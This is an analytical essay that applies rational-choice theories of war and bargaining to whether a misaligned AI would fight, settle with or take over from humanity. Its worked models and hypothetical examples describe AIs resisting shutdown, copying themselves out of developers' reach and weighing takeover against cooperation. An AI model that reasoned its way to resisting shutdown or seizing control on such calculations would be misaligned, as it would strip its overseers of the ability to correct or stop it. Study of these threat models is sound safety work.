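# Would a capable AI start a conflict with humanity? Rational choice, bargaining and the causes of war

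## The question and the terms it needs

Several AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans without supervision. If such systems had goals that conflicted with people's, the two sides might fight, or they might reach an agreement, as states with conflicting interests usually do. Philosophers, lawyers, economists and AI researchers disagree about which is more likely, and they have borrowed many of their analytical tools from the study of war between states.

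Conflict, or war, here means a contest by force between AI and humans that costs both sides something. Either side can attack first, an AI by seizing control or humans by shutting the AI down, regardless of who legally owns it. A settlement is a division of what is in dispute that both sides accept instead of fighting. A takeover is an AI, or a group of AIs, gaining control that humans cannot reverse, with or without violence. Either a war or a takeover can therefore happen without the other.

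### Misaligned goals

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers, or humanity at large, want it to have. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein expect AGI to be misaligned by default. The difficulty is that developers shape a system's goals only indirectly, through training. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein describes two ways this can go wrong. Developers may reward something slightly different from what they want, or the system may learn a goal that fits the training environment but leads to unintended behavior in a new one.

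Saying that an AI has goals need not imply anything about whether it is conscious. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats an AI system's preferences as a summary of what the system reliably does, and this definition is enough for modeling conflict.

Misalignment comes in degrees, and even a mild case gives humans a motive to switch an AI off or reprogram it. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with an overlap of 80%. Saklakov (2026) uses the word more narrowly in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, where a misaligned agent is one whose reward includes no penalty for harming or disempowering humans. An AI with strange ambitions and a strong aversion to hurting people would count as misaligned on the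 broad definition but not on Saklakov's. The narrow definition makes misalignment seem more likely to lead to conflict, partly because it rules out one thing that might restrain an AI.

The usual explanation for why an AI with an odd goal would want anything humans have is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share certain intermediate ones, including acquiring resources and staying in operation. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson gives the example of an AI meant to clean a factory, which is more likely to succeed if it can amass the supplies it needs. It also cannot clean anything once someone has switched it off. In another of Thompson's examples, an AI that wants paperclips needs zinc, which humans own.

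Saklakov builds on a mathematical version of the point about shutdown, a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues about idealised agents that choose optimally in a broad class of decision problems. For most of the reward functions such an agent might have, the best course of action avoids states that close off its future options, and shutdown is the clearest example. A switched-off agent collects no further reward, so any agent that expects to gain by continuing loses by stopping. The exceptions are agents whose reward comes from being stopped.

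This gives an AI some reason to want resources and to avoid shutdown, but it does not show that the reason outweighs what the AI would lose by acting on it. Matthew Barnett, an essayist on the economics of AI, objects that if people read the argument as a prediction of takeover, it would also predict that large countries spend their time trying to conquer neighbours with different goals, which they do not. The objection seems right against that reading. Instrumental convergence explains why humans and a misaligned AI would have a dispute over land, energy, computing power and the off-switch. Whether the dispute turns into a fight depends on what each side could win by force, what it would lose by fighting, and what it would have if it stayed at peace.

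### Three levels of power and two claims about peace

The chance of victory, written *p*, is the probability that the AI side wins if there is a war. A low-power AI has a *p* close to zero. A moderate-power AI has some chance against humanity but cannot be sure of winning. A high-power AI could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to.

These levels depend on the opposition. In the 2024 discussion under Leong's forum post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett observed that inventing a gun gives someone little power if other people have guns too, and that high intelligence gives little power in a world already full of very smart agents. A system that is high-power against humans alone might be only moderate-power against humans with capable AIs on their side.

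Authors who seem to contradict each other are often writing about AIs with different levels of power. Goldstein deals with a wide middle range. He argues that much weaker systems pose little risk, and that models of strategy apply no more to vastly stronger ones than to people who step on ant-hills. Saklakov assumes that any takeover attempt succeeds, so the whole analysis is about very powerful AIs. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which, in a passage that Mohseni quotes, "may simply not need anything from humans". Thompson starts with an AI that humans can still punish and goes on to one that they cannot even escape.

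The statement "a rational AI would not start a war" can mean two quite separate things.

The weak-AI claim is that an AI with little power will not attack because it would lose. Suppose that control of everything is worth 100 units to an AI and that its chance of victory is 1%. An attack is then worth at most 1 unit, and less if fighting would damage the AI. If the AI can get 5 units by working peacefully, attacking is a mistake. But if humans are about to delete it, peace is worth nothing to the AI, and a 1% chance of victory may be worth taking. Salib and Goldstein make a related point about the law: an AI that already expects to be shut down has little to fear from further penalties. The weak-AI claim therefore depends on the AI having something to lose as well as being weak.

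The other meaning, the strong-AI claim, is that a high-power AI need not attack, because both sides know it would win and the weaker side yields. Similarly, a small state may accept the terms of a large army at its border without a fight. For peace to follow, humans have to recognise how badly they would lose, and the AI has to prefer a handover to destroying them. Thompson's reason for that preference is that a patient AI with no rivals would take some of what humans produce but leave them enough to keep producing, because ruining them would reduce what it could take later. Thompson calls such a ruler a rational autocrat.

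Neither claim covers moderate-power AI. At a *p* of 20%, attack is not hopeless for the AI and surrender is not the obvious choice for humans. *Agenda*, a research programme on trade with partially misaligned AIs, imagines such an AI proposing to its developers that it not try to take over, that they not try to delete it, and that the two sides split things 80/20 in the humans' favour. The developers then reveal defences the AI had not accounted for, which show that its real odds were nearer 5%, and its share falls to match. Such a deal is possible in principle because war would destroy part of what both sides want, so there are terms that both prefer to fighting. It also requires somebody to be ready to negotiate. Salib told Transformer, in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one."

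### Four outcomes

Humans care about more than keeping the peace, so it helps to distinguish war from three peaceful outcomes, each of which could still go badly for people.

A *war* could start when developers try to shut down a system they have caught deceiving them. Copies of the system running elsewhere disable power and communications to stop the developers, and the fighting spreads. It destroys some of what existed at the start, so whichever side wins has less to take over.

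*Capitulation* is a settlement in which the weaker side gives up nearly everything without a fight. For example, an AI might demonstrate that it controls the power grids and the weapons, and governments might hand over authority that no later election can recover, without anyone dying. Mohseni explains how an agreement can be peaceful, acceptable to both parties and still terrible for one of them. Bargaining guarantees each party only what it would get if the talks failed, and for humans that could be far less than they had before AI existed. If failed talks would leave humans with 10% of their former welfare, they would be better off accepting terms that left them 11%.

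*Lawful accumulation of wealth and power by AIs.* AIs take jobs, save, invest and buy property without breaking any laws, and in time they own most things. In the same 2024 discussion, Barnett distinguished two futures that people call "disempowerment". In one, humans receive less than 1% of world income but live very well, and AIs treat them decently. In the other, humans live in perpetual poverty and oppression. Barnett considers the first acceptable and more or less the default. Mohseni is less optimistic, because AIs that can outbid humans for land, energy and materials can reduce what humans have without any violence. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half, without any war against them, once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

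*Lasting cooperation.* Salib and Goldstein give the example of humans supplying AIs with computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. They imagine billions of such exchanges, each leaving both parties a little better off. But the benefits may not reach all humans. In one of Mohseni's worked cases, a small group controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, as the owners of chip factories might. Even if the AI cares nothing for humans, this group stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent of it. Everyone else comes to rely on the AI's goodwill much earlier. Trade could therefore continue for a long time and still leave most people poorer.

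Capitulation to an AI is always a takeover if humans cannot undo it. An AI's lawful accumulation of power may gradually become a takeover without anyone noticing when it does.

### Where the debate came from and how far apart the views are

The debate goes back to 1995, when the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, given that war is costly and some peaceful division of the stakes should suit both sides better. In April 2024 Barnett applied this thinking to AI in the comments under Leong's post about a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Barnett argued that economic models of war already treat the parties as entirely misaligned and still do not predict war as the normal result, because fighting is usually costlier and riskier than trade. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, replied that economists are still confused about what causes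 wars, and that many departures from the simplest model do predict them. For example, if the AI side puts its chance of winning at 99% and humans put their own at 50%, each will demand more than the other is willing to grant. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which circulated as a draft in 2024 and appeared in the journal *AI and Society* in July 2025, argues that the usual causes of war are especially likely to be present between AIs and humans. Goldstein has credited a comment thread between Barnett and Dai as part of the inspiration for the paper. Earlier work mostly compared peace with war, but Mohseni's paper, from November 2026, compares the peaceful bargain with the world before AI.

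Views on the risk remain very far apart. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the first of the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November. In the text, which Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He would put the odds at about even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes for much better odds than that, but thinks the risk is exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He makes clear in the lecture that these judgements don't come from a quantitative model. In September he had given personal estimates of 4% for a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un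 miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

Barnett expects that unaligned AIs will mostly join society, seek legal rights and trade their labour for property, and that they will not try to overthrow human institutions by force (*Matthew Barnett's Shortform*).

Part of this gap comes from terminology. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AIs are in charge on Earth and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the US military. That could happen without a war, and a world in which humans receive less than 1% of income might fit the description. Barnett could accept such a world if people in it lived well, whereas Christiano regards the loss of human self-determination as a disaster even if everyone survives.

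But there is also a factual disagreement about timing. Barnett argued in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that unaligned agents would probably appear before any AI overwhelmingly surpassed human abilities, so the early ones would lack the power to take over the world. Christiano told reporters in October 2026 that there was a real chance that AIs humanity would find it very hard to prevail against would arrive within six to eighteen months (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*). If Christiano is right, the weak-AI claim may not hold for much longer, and little time remains to work out terms with AIs that could still lose a conflict.

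## Why rational opponents usually prefer a settlement to a war

Even bitter opponents have a reason to settle, because fighting uses up part of what they are fighting over. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues that a good explanation of a war must therefore show why the two sides could not agree beforehand on something better for both. Historians often show only that the leaders expected to gain more than they would lose, which doesn't explain why they fought instead of settling. If one country is going to end up with a province anyway, both would do better if it received the province at the start and nobody died. This is true even when the fighting does little damage and the winner thinks its gains far outweigh its losses.

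Fearon gives the example of two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. They can also fight, which costs each person $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each, which is half of $100 minus the $20 cost. Neither should accept less than that, and any split that gives each person between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting.

### The bargaining range

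Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a version of the model in which fighting shrinks the prize itself. Suppose that the AI side and humans are in dispute over a pool of resources of size 1. If they fight, the AI side wins everything with probability *p*, humans win everything with probability 1 − *p*, and the war destroys a fraction *d* of the pool. Then:

- War is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI.
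- War is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humans.

The AI will refuse any share smaller than *p*(1 − *d*). Humans keep whatever the AI does not get, so they will concede at most 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Any AI share between those two numbers is better than war for both sides, and these shares make up the bargaining range.

If each side is equally likely to win and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources (*p* = 0.5, *d* = 0.2), fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. The AI will accept any share of 0.4 or more, and humans will let it have up to 0.6. Goldstein applies the model to AI with the same numbers but misprints the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is the value of war to humans. Using it here would put both ends of the range at 0.4 and leave no room to bargain.

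| AI's chance of victory (*p*) | Cost of war (*d*) | Value of war to the AI | Value of war to humans | AI shares that beat war for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.24 to 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 to 1 |

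The width of the range is always *d*. A stronger AI can expect a larger share, but the width depends only on how much the war would waste.

Where the two sides settle within the range depends on how they bargain. Powell considers a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If humans make it, they offer the AI *p*(1 − *d*), which is just enough to stop it fighting, and they end up with *d* more than they would expect from war. They should prefer this to fighting however large the concession is. If the AI makes the offer, it gains the *d* instead. With even odds, then, humans keep 0.6 if they make the offer and 0.4 if the AI does. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the economic theory of conflict, describes a compromise between these extremes, in which each side's share equals its chance of winning. An AI with a 20% chance would get 20%. If both sides know the odds and striking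 first brings no advantage, neither has a reason to attack, because a certain 20% is better than a 20% chance at a damaged whole.

A peaceful settlement may require a change in who owns what. In Powell's terms, a side is dissatisfied if it values war above what it already has. At most one side can be dissatisfied at a time, since the two war values add up to less than the whole pool. But an AI that owns nothing will be dissatisfied as soon as it has any real chance of victory, unless it would also lose something outside the pool by attacking, such as its own survival. In the first row of the table, humans have to give the AI at least 4% of the resources to make peace its better option. If they insist on keeping everything, the AI will prefer war even though a bargaining range exists.

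Two sides also do not always reach a deal, even when there are deals that both would prefer to war. Each wants the deal that favours it most, and each can gain by committing to a demand before the other does. Baliga and Sjöström use an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people bargaining by post each sign a letter that binds them to their own price. By the time the letters arrive, neither can give way. In the 1750s Britain and France both built forts in the Ohio River Valley to claim it. Neither government wanted a war, but their forces clashed and neither could back down. Similarly, an AI might copy itself to computers that its developers cannot reach while the developers install an automatic shutdown that they cannot cancel, each side expecting the other to yield.

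### When the AI is certain to win

For a high-power AI, *p* is 1 or close to it. War is then worth 1 − *d* to the AI and nothing to humans. If the war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the AI needs at least 0.8 from a settlement, so humans can keep at most 0.2. If it would destroy only 1%, humans can keep at most 0.01.

When both sides know who would win, they cannot disagree about the odds, which removes one cause of war. This certainty also limits the weaker side's share to the amount that fighting would destroy. The humans in this example get 20% because taking it by force would destroy that much, not because the AI recognises their claim to it.

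Fearon's version of the model counts each side's costs separately, which makes it clearer whose costs matter. The AI's minimum share is its chance of victory minus its own cost of fighting. If the AI is certain to win, humans can therefore keep no more than war would cost the AI. The harm that war would do to humans makes them readier to give in, but it does not raise the most they can hope to keep. A war that killed most people but left the AI's factories and data centres running would cost the AI little.

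Mohseni reaches the same limit with a different model and adds a measure of how much humans need. If an AI cares nothing for humans and can produce everything it wants without them, the largest share it will leave them equals the fraction of its output they could destroy if talks failed. Humans can live well on that share if AI makes the resources they keep productive enough. In the formula Mohseni uses for computations, if resources in human hands become *s* times as productive, humans need 1/*s* of the total to be as well off as before AI. A share of 0.2 is therefore enough if productivity rises more than fivefold, and a share of 0.01 is enough if it rises more than a hundredfold.

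An AI that still depends on people will concede more to avoid a war. If it would lose 10% of its output without human work, and humans could destroy another 1% by fighting, humans could demand up to 11% of that output in a settlement. Both losses could shrink as AI improves, and what humans would keep depends heavily on how small they could become.

These figures are all upper limits. If the AI dictates the terms, humans could get nothing, and in Powell's version of the model they would then be no better off than if they had fought and lost. In Fearon's version, the lives they could lose by fighting also count against war, so surrender is still the rational choice. The strong-AI claim about peace therefore holds in this model, but peace here means that humans surrender.

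It is less clear whether people would actually yield. In the standard model, a side that knows exactly what its opponent demands always prefers conceding to fighting. Powell points out that Britain did the opposite in 1939, becoming more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Powell concludes that something besides ignorance must sometimes cause war, and a likely cause is that one side cannot trust the other to keep the settlement. The case is only a partial guide to a hopeless war, since Britain did not expect to lose. But it is a reason to doubt that humans would give up 80% of everything just because they expected fighting to leave them worse off.

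### The premises of the argument for peace

The argument that a rational AI and rational humans will settle can be set out like this:

1. War would destroy something of value.
2. Both sides agree on the odds of victory and the cost of fighting.
3. Each side can count on the other to keep a settlement.
4. The two sides can divide the stakes, or one can compensate the other for giving them up.
5. Each side acts as one rational agent.
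6. Therefore, the two sides will settle.

Researchers have tried to work out whether such a list is complete. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* builds on Fearon to classify the ways in which agents that maximise expected value could still end up with a wasteful outcome. It presents the classification as complete apart from a few implausible edge cases. Completeness is hard to achieve because, for example, the contest of binding demands described above can lead to war even when neither side has private information. The conclusion that rational opponents will usually settle therefore also depends on a bargaining process that does not reward such tactics.

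*If war destroys nothing*, the bargaining range shrinks to a single point, and neither side has a reason to prefer a deal to fighting. An agent that enjoyed fighting for its own sake would seek war out, a possibility that Fearon mentions and sets aside. Powell raises a more practical problem, which is that the simple model leaves out the expense of keeping the peace. Each side may have to go on paying for defences to deter the other. If a war would destroy 20% of the resources, but guarding against each other indefinitely would use up 25%, fighting once to remove the threat could be the less wasteful choice. Premise 1 therefore supports peace only if war would destroy more than deterrence would use up.

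If the two sides disagree about their odds of winning, each may demand more than the other will give, and then no settlement satisfies both, however wasteful the war would be.

If one side cannot trust the other to keep a settlement, it may fight now even though the terms on offer are better than war, because it does not expect them to last.

If one side does not act as a single agent, a war that is bad for that side can still benefit whoever decides to fight it. Leaders may gain from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon leaves such cases out of his model but considers them very important in practice. Powell adds that rival factions within a country may go to war abroad because they cannot trust each other with the gains from peace, even when a united country would not fight. Likewise, a government could refuse a deal with an AI that would benefit its citizens because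 its officials would lose power.

Readers of the online introduction to Goldstein's paper questioned premise 5. One doubted that there would be a single human party and a single AI party. Goldstein answered that the paper needs only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with states. That answer supports the claim that war could happen, but the argument for peace also requires everyone with the power to start a war to accept the settlement or be held to it by someone else. A deal between one company and its AI would not bind a second company's AI, or a government that objected to the terms. Another reader compared a dangerous AI to a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate. If an AI does not change its behaviour in response to offers, no offer can prevent a conflict, and the bargaining model does not apply.

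### Can the two sides share control?

Land, energy and computing power are easy to divide, but the power to switch an AI off is harder to divide because humans seem either to have it or not. The same goes for who rules. If one side must get everything, no settlement lies inside the bargaining range. In the example with even odds, war is worth 0.4 to each side, so the side that would get nothing from a settlement would rather fight.

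Fearon accepts that indivisible stakes could cause a rational war but doubts that they often do. Most disputes involve several issues, so a side that gives way on one can get something in return on another. One side can also pay the other to give way. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Baliga and Sjöström add that Carthage avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents. If payment will not work, the parties can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts.

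Fearon's hardest example of a seemingly indivisible stake is the Spanish throne, because a dispute over which prince should occupy it led to the Franco-Prussian War. The two candidates could have alternated, with one ruling for three years and the other for one. Presumably nobody proposed this, and it would have broken so many conventions that no government could have carried it out. Fearon concludes that when stakes seem indivisible, the obstacle is usually politics and custom rather than the thing itself. Such obstacles still lead to wars, though, and nationalism has made territory harder to trade than it was in the seventeenth century. Baliga and Sjöström also cite scholars who argue that sacred places allow no compromise, or that pride and ideology can rule one out. If neither side would accept anything short of complete victory, war is no longer wasteful in the economist's sense, because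 no alternative would suit both better. Some people might refuse any compromise over human rule of the Earth.

Control over an off-switch is easier to divide than it looks. Humans could keep the power to shut down some copies of an AI but not others, or to shut it down only for stated reasons and with the consent of several institutions. They could promise to store the system and restart it later. Or they could keep an unrestricted switch and give the AI something in return, such as computing time for its own projects. Constitutions already divide political authority by subject, territory and term of office.

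Control over the off-switch is a harder problem because it affects every later negotiation. Goldstein argues that an AI loses power if it accepts an off-switch and gains power if it wins the right to improve itself. On self-improvement, Goldstein writes, "No obvious compromise is possible", because even a limited right to it shifts some power to the AI. A side payment does not solve the problem, because humans who can switch the AI off whenever they like can also stop paying it.

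Powell argues that all cases of indivisible stakes are problems of trust. Suppose the two sides replace the war with a lottery that gives the AI full control with probability *p* and humans full control otherwise. Each side has the same chance of winning as in a war, and nothing gets destroyed. The lottery is worth *p* to the AI, which is more than the *p*(1 − *d*) it expects from war, and humans gain in the same way. So even when nobody can divide the prize, there is an agreement that both sides prefer to war.

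It is still difficult to get the loser to accept the result. With even odds and *d* = 0.2, a coin toss is worth 0.5 to each side beforehand, compared with 0.4 for war. But if humans lose the toss, honouring the result gives them nothing, while fighting is still worth 0.4, so they would do better to break the agreement. The AI can foresee this and may not agree to the toss. Powell compares the situation to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of going to court but is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling. He therefore treats indivisibility as a form of commitment problem and not as a separate cause of war. For AI, this means that inventing a fair way to share an off-switch would solve only part of the problem, because somebody would also have to make sure that both sides kept to it.

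An AI's attitude to risk can make even land or computing power hard to share. Fearon assumes that each side likes a certain half of the stakes at least as much as a fifty-fifty gamble on all or nothing. Suppose again that the odds are even and war would destroy 10% of the resources. An AI that values resources in simple proportion needs a share of 0.45 to stay at peace. An AI that gets less and less from each extra unit, so that its satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, will settle for 0.225. But an AI that can advance its goal mainly with large amounts of resources, so that its satisfaction rises with the square of its share, needs about 0.64. Humans will concede at most 0.55, so no fixed division can satisfy both. Both sides would still prefer a lottery to war, but the loser would again have to be made to comply.

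So if developers could choose, they would do well to build AIs that prefer a safe, modest share to a gamble. This would help most when the outcome of a war is uncertain. An AI that is certain to win and knows how much it would lose by fighting faces no gamble, and in this example all three AIs would then demand a share of at least 0.9.

### Does it matter what the AI values?

The formulas don't include how much the two sides' values differ. They assume that each side wants as large a share as it can get. Barnett relied on this when he argued, in the discussion under Leong's post, that war is wasteful whatever the parties value. He compared AIs with genetically engineered people and computer emulations of human minds. Many people expect those groups to compromise with ordinary humans because the groups would share human values. He thinks the losses from war are enough to explain the compromise,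 and that an AI would face those losses too.

Barnett is right that the basic result does not require shared values, but values affect how much each side would gain or lose from a war or a settlement. The ruin of a city is a loss to humans but may not be one to an AI that has no use for cities. Whether any fixed share of resources will satisfy an AI can also depend on what it wants them for, as the example of the three AIs shows. An AI that wanted humans gone as an end in itself would gain little from a settlement that left them alive.

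Wei Dai replied that the theory of war is too unsettled to deserve much deference. Dai also pointed out that an agent will refuse any settlement worse than what it expects to get by fighting, so anything that inflates that expectation can lead to war. Dai thought war might even be the default among agents that care only about results.

Dai's description of the field is fair. A lecturer whose slides are on MIT OpenCourseWare (2023) tells students that why wars happen is "not a settled question", but that theories can still be useful. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further and argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. On this view, explaining why a particular dispute turned violent is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If so, we can use the model to identify conditions that make war possible, but not to estimate how likely AIs and humans are to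 fight. It therefore doesn't support confident predictions of either peace or war.

Barnett agreed that such a war was plausible, with a probability that might exceed 10%, but did not think it was the default. Humans are already irrational, yet most are not living in a war zone at any given time, and Barnett saw no reason why replacing one irrational side with a more rational one should make war more likely. Dai suggested that empathy helps to keep the peace among humans and might be missing in AIs. Barnett answered that people presumably had empathy in 1500 too, when war was more common, and that greater wealth, more trade or an older population could explain the decline just as well. Neither had evidence to settle the point. The comparison with humans is more informative about moderate-power AI than about high-power AI, since peace between states often depends on each side's ability to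 inflict heavy losses on an attacker.

Dai also raised the question of what resources it would take to keep the peace. Both sides would need some arrangement that convinced them the other would not cheat, and it would have to use fewer resources than the war would destroy. Elaborate inspections and guarantees could be worthwhile if a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, but if it would destroy only 1%, the two sides would need a way of trusting each other that used less than that.

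## When seizing control would serve an AI's goals better than cooperating

The bargaining model shows which settlements an AI should accept, but it assumes that someone has offered one. Without an offer, an AI still has to choose between doing the work people give it and trying to take control. Discussions of takeover often focus on what an AI could win and leave out what it would have if it never tried.

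### Getting rich within the law

Barnett argued for staying peaceful in a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. An AI that wants paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services, and spend the income on a huge number of them. It would have to fight a war to take over the world instead. Everyone whose plans a takeover would spoil would have a reason to resist, including other AIs that care nothing for humans. The plot might also leak, and if it failed, humans could shut the AI down.

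Another commenter answered that Barnett was only denying that takeover would be easy. Barnett disagreed, saying that even an easy takeover would not be worthwhile if the AI calculated that it would end up one paperclip worse off. He added that the advantage of takeover over compromise may shrink as takeover gets easier.

The abilities that would help an AI win a war could also help it earn more in peacetime, so becoming more capable does not always make attacking the better choice. Suppose that a war would destroy 2% of all resources and the winner would take the rest. An AI with a 20% chance of victory can expect 19.6% of the total from attacking (0.2 × 0.98), so it should stay peaceful if it expects to earn 30% through trade. If its chance of victory later rises to 99%, attacking is worth about 97%. It should still stay peaceful if it expects to own 98% through trade, but not if it expects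 only 90%.

Barnett's claim therefore depends on the AI's lawful wealth keeping up with its strength, which might not happen. Governments can tax or confiscate a fortune, and they would have a strong motive to do so if AIs came to own nearly everything. A war might also waste far less than 2% of what an AI cares about. If the AI hopes to use the Sun's energy for millions of years, a fifty-year setback from war would be trivial. Even humans too weak to fight could threaten its plans, because they might build another AI with different goals.

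For cooperation to be the better choice, an AI must also be able to pursue its goals peacefully. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, points out that if a misaligned AI openly started making paperclips now, its developers would soon modify it or shut it down. Barnett compares takeover with a legal position that AIs do not yet have.

### What an AI has to weigh

Carlsmith analyses the same choice by comparing an AI's best plan for takeover with its best plan that leaves humans in control. The answer depends on five things:

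- *Satisfaction* is how much the AI values its best peaceful option.
- *Ambition* is how much it values the situation it would be in after a successful takeover.
- *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.
- *Chance of success* is the AI's own estimate of how likely its best takeover plan is to work.
- *Failure aversion* is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

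Carlsmith does not write this as a formula, but an AI that weighs outcomes by their probability should attempt a takeover if

*p* × (ambition − inhibition) + (1 − *p*) × (value of failure) > satisfaction.

In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, in which case she would have to live abroad under a false name. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she values her present life at 50, the money and the life in hiding at 90, and getting caught at 0, and that her dislike of lying and stealing takes 15 off the value of success. The theft is then worth 0.5 × (90 − 15) = 37.5, which is less than 50, so she keeps her job. If her chance of success rose to 70%, the theft would be worth 52.5 and she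 would steal. Doubling her dislike of lying and stealing would stop her again, and so would a pay rise that made her present life worth 55.

Developers therefore have several ways to prevent a takeover attempt, and none has to work perfectly. Carlsmith compares this with crime, which societies reduce by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong.

In the same framework, Barnett's argument is that satisfaction would be high and that AIs would lose a lot by attempting a takeover. A sceptical reader of Carlsmith's first essay guessed instead that AIs would value their best peaceful option at close to zero. The reader expected almost no overlap between the AIs' values and ours, and did not think humans could successfully commit to sharing the future with them. If satisfaction and the value of failure are both zero, any chance of success justifies an attempt, provided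 the AI's ambition outweighs its inhibitions. The reader also doubted that people could steer such AIs towards harmless plans, because the AIs would choose plans that looked harmless but gradually strengthened their position.

### If takeover were very easy

Carlsmith uses the framework to show how much the classic arguments for AI risk assume. Writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky usually have in mind an AI that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Such an AI hardly needs to consider failure, and it can probably find a route that its inhibitions do not rule out. If it is averse to killing people, for example, it might design another system to do the killing. Even a slight preference for being in control can then make takeover the better choice.

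In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists and make some spares. Carlsmith points out that this makes sense only if takeover takes almost no effort and carries almost no risk. A 1% risk that the attempt would lead to the AI's shutdown and the loss of its paperclip would make the plan much less appealing. Other interests would also make it less appealing. For example, someone who wanted a paperclip but also wanted to spend a week with their family would be unlikely to leave for a month to take over the world.

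Whether seizing control would serve an AI's goals also depends on what it would be taking over. Most people might like to be given a peaceful and prosperous kingdom, but far fewer would want to rule one they had first destroyed with nuclear weapons. An AI that needed working factories and power stations would have the same reason to avoid a destructive war, even if it did not care about the people in them.

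None of this rules out an easy takeover. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI could overpower everyone else if AI abilities rose very fast. But by then, somewhat weaker AIs would already have been improving cybersecurity and monitoring, and rival projects might have strong systems of their own. Carlsmith is less hopeful about a world that relies on powerful AIs to restrain each other. Humans could lose control if the AIs joined forces, or if each separately stopped following instructions.

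### How the threat of shutdown changes the choice

Saklakov quantifies one reason for an AI to seize control, which is to stop humans from switching it off. In this model, the AI earns a reward *r* at each step for continuing its task. It values a reward one step later at γ times the same reward now, where γ is its discount factor. As long as it cooperates, there is a fixed chance at each step that humans will shut it down permanently. Saklakov calls this chance *p*, but it is written here as *h* because *p* already stands for the chance of victory.

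A cooperating AI earns *r* now. It has a 1 − *h* chance of still running at the next step, so that step's reward is worth γ(1 − *h*)*r* today. The reward after that is worth γ²(1 − *h*)²*r*, and so on. Added together, cooperation is worth

*r* / (1 − γ(1 − *h*)).

An AI that confronts humans pays a one-off cost *C* and earns nothing in the step when it takes control. After that it collects *r* for ever, with no danger of shutdown. Confrontation is worth

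γ*r* / (1 − γ) − *C*.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50.25*r* and confrontation 99*r* − *C*. Confrontation is therefore the better choice if the AI loses less than about 48.75*r* by it (*C*). The AI would give up as much as nearly 49 steps' reward to remove a 1% risk because the risk recurs at every step. Without that risk, cooperation would be worth 100*r*, so the threat of shutdown roughly halves its value.

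Without that threat, the AI would not confront humans even if there were no penalty for doing so, because it would get 99*r* instead of 100*r*. Takeover in Saklakov's model brings safety but no extra resources. An AI would have more reason to attack than the model implies if it could use everything humans own after taking control, and less if it could get steadily richer by trading.

Saklakov also argues that almost every misaligned AI would have an incentive to confront humans. This argument relies on the theorem by Turner and colleagues about avoiding shutdown, but Saklakov's own examples include misaligned AIs that should not fight, such as the one above if it would lose 50*r* through confrontation. The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges arguments that use this theorem and a similar one to conclude that AIs with many different goals would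 try to disempower humanity.

### If the attempt could fail

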